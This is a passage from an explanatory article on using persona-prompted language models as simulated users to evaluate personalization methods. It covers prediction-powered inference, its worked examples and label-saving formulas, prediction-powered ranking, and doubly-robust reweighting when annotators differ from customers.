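| Demographics only | 65% | 30% |
| One generic shopper | 40% | 60% |
| No persona | 45% | 65% |

The personas clearly contained useful information, but each measure had only 20 tests, so a score of 15 correct could plausibly reflect a true accuracy from 53% to 89%. Benomar and colleagues also began with more than 90 candidate tests and dropped those without a clear human result, which are probably the hardest to predict. They compared four ways of asking the question on the same 40 tests, so the best one may have scored highest partly by luck. With that format, Claude Opus 4.5 got 60% of all 40 tests right, compared with 78% for Sonnet.

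In another experiment with books, jokes and films, accuracy rose with the gap between two items' average ratings. Simulation was therefore least reliable when the averages were close, and most personalization methods score within a point or two of one another in tests with people. The shop's tests also had one winning design for the whole population, so a simulation could predict the winner without getting each customer's preferences right. A better test for personalization would withhold the human results of a study like PRISM-X from the simulation's builder, then check whether the simulation predicts which method people preferred.

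### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

A simulator with known errors can still save human labels. The builder has simulated users judge many cases and people judge a random few of the same kind, then measures the simulator's error on the cases that both judged. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and its estimate is

estimate = h + k(S − s)

Here h is the average human judgement on the shared cases, s is the average simulated judgement on those cases, and S is the average simulated judgement on all the other cases. With k = 1, the formula gives S − (s − h), which is the simulated result minus its measured error. With a smaller k, the result depends less on the simulator.

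Suppose simulated users prefer method A's answers to method B's in 62% of 10,000 cases. On another 500 cases, simulated users prefer A's answers in 60% and people do in 54%. The simulator overstates A's share by 6 points there, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%. If simulated users and people agree on 80% of those 500 cases, the estimate is most precise when k is about 0.58, which gives 54 + 0.58 × (62 − 60) = 55.2%.

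The 500 human judgements alone give a 95% interval of 49.6% to 58.4%, which includes 50% and so doesn't establish that people prefer A. With k = 0.58, the interval is 51.6% to 58.7%, about as narrow as 760 human judgements alone would give.

Subtracting the full error saves labels only if the simulator's errors vary less from case to case than people's judgements do, with a small allowance for the size of the simulated sample. For evenly split choices, this requires agreement on slightly more than three-quarters of cases. With the best k, the share of labels saved is

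ρ²/(1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between human and simulated judgements, n is the number of shared cases and N is the number of simulated-only cases. The table uses n = 500 and N = 10,000.

| Simulator's agreement with people | Labels needed with k = 1 | Labels needed with the best k |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 61% more | 5% fewer |
| 75% | 5% more | 24% fewer |
| 80% | 15% fewer | 34% fewer |
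| 90% | 55% fewer | 61% fewer |

The judging twins in PRISM-X ordered 61% of pairs correctly, so a simulator of that quality would save almost no labels. People's mistakes also limit the savings. If they choose wrongly one time in five, even a simulator that predicted their real preferences perfectly would agree with only 80% of their answers and save about a third of the labels.

*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2026) found savings of up to 30%. Its persona-prompted users predicted real people's ratings of films, jokes, music and books from each person's history. The paper also extends the formula to simulators whose errors aren't a constant shift or scaling, such as one that avoids extreme ratings.

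### From two methods to a ranking

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) applies the correction to a whole ranking. It estimates how often people prefer each model to the others, then gives each model a range of possible positions. If two of 12 models are clearly better than a given model and seven are clearly worse, its range is third to fifth place. In large samples, the ranges contain every model's true position at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

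Their simulated judges were ordinary language models without personas. GPT-4 made 6,336 comparisons between 12 chatbots, and people judged 990 of the same cases, or 15 for each pair of chatbots. GPT-4's judgements alone gave seven chatbots, including the top two, a different most likely rank from the one based on 6,336 human judgements. After the correction, the most likely rank differed for three. Corrected judgements from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus improved on the 990 human judgements alone, but those from GPT-3.5 did not.

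For personalization methods, such ranges would be more informative than a single τ. A builder could see that three methods might each rank anywhere from second to fourth, which a single ranking does not show.

### When annotators differ from users

The correction assumes that the shared cases are a random sample of the cases that matter. Suppose 80% of annotators use chatbots daily, but only half of a service's customers do. Method A leads by 4 points among daily users and has no lead among occasional users, so its real lead among customers is 2 points. The simulator shows a lead of 5 points for both groups. Its average error among annotators is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 points, and subtracting this gives a corrected lead of 3.2 points, which is still too high. If the builder first reweights the annotators to match the customers, the average error is 3 points and the corrected lead is 2.

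*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) combines this reweighting with a model that predicts human ratings, partly from the ratings of persona-prompted users. The result is reliable if either the weights or the predictions are good enough, but the method fails if both are poor. In the example, a model that correctly predicted leads of 4 and 0 points would leave no error to subtract, so wrong weights would do no harm.

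In tests on conversations from PRISM, the 95% intervals from this method contained the true average 93% of the time, while those from the ordinary correction never did. But GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings in that experiment, and the persona ratings were mostly the same ratings with added errors. On DICES, a dataset of real people's safety ratings, the intervals contained the true average 86% of the time with this method and 1% with the ordinary correction.

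Guerdan and colleagues also measured how well actual persona-prompted models matched people on DICES. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. By the formula above, these would save at most 5% and 18% of labels, respectively. The method also assumes that annotators and customers with the same recorded characteristics would give the same ratings on average. Reweighting by age and education can't help if customers differ from annotators in something that nobody recorded.

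### Averages and individuals

None of these corrections makes the simulator better at predicting a particular person. If the simulator swaps Ana's and Ben's preferences, the errors cancel, so the average error is zero and there is nothing to subtract. Even if the average error were 6 points, subtracting 6 from everyone's score would leave the two preferences swapped.

The correction can still give an accurate average for personalization methods if people judge answers written for them. Ana would compare the answers each method produced for her, and Ben would do the same with his, so the human average would measure how well each method suits individuals. If the simulator swapped their preferences, the corrected average would still be accurate, but the simulator would save fewer human labels.

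To pair PersonalLLM's simulated users with real people, the builder must first fit weights to each annotator. Without such a pairing, the simulation can still predict which method will win overall. An ordinary test at the 5% level allows a 2.5% chance of a false win for each method. Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues shift some of that allowance toward the predicted winner, for example to 3.75% and 1.25%. They proved that with this split, the test keeps at least half of its ordinary chance of detecting a real difference even if the prediction is wrong. In their experiments, using only the predicted winner reduced the number of human labels needed for films, where the simulated users were accurate, but could increase it for jokes, where they were not.
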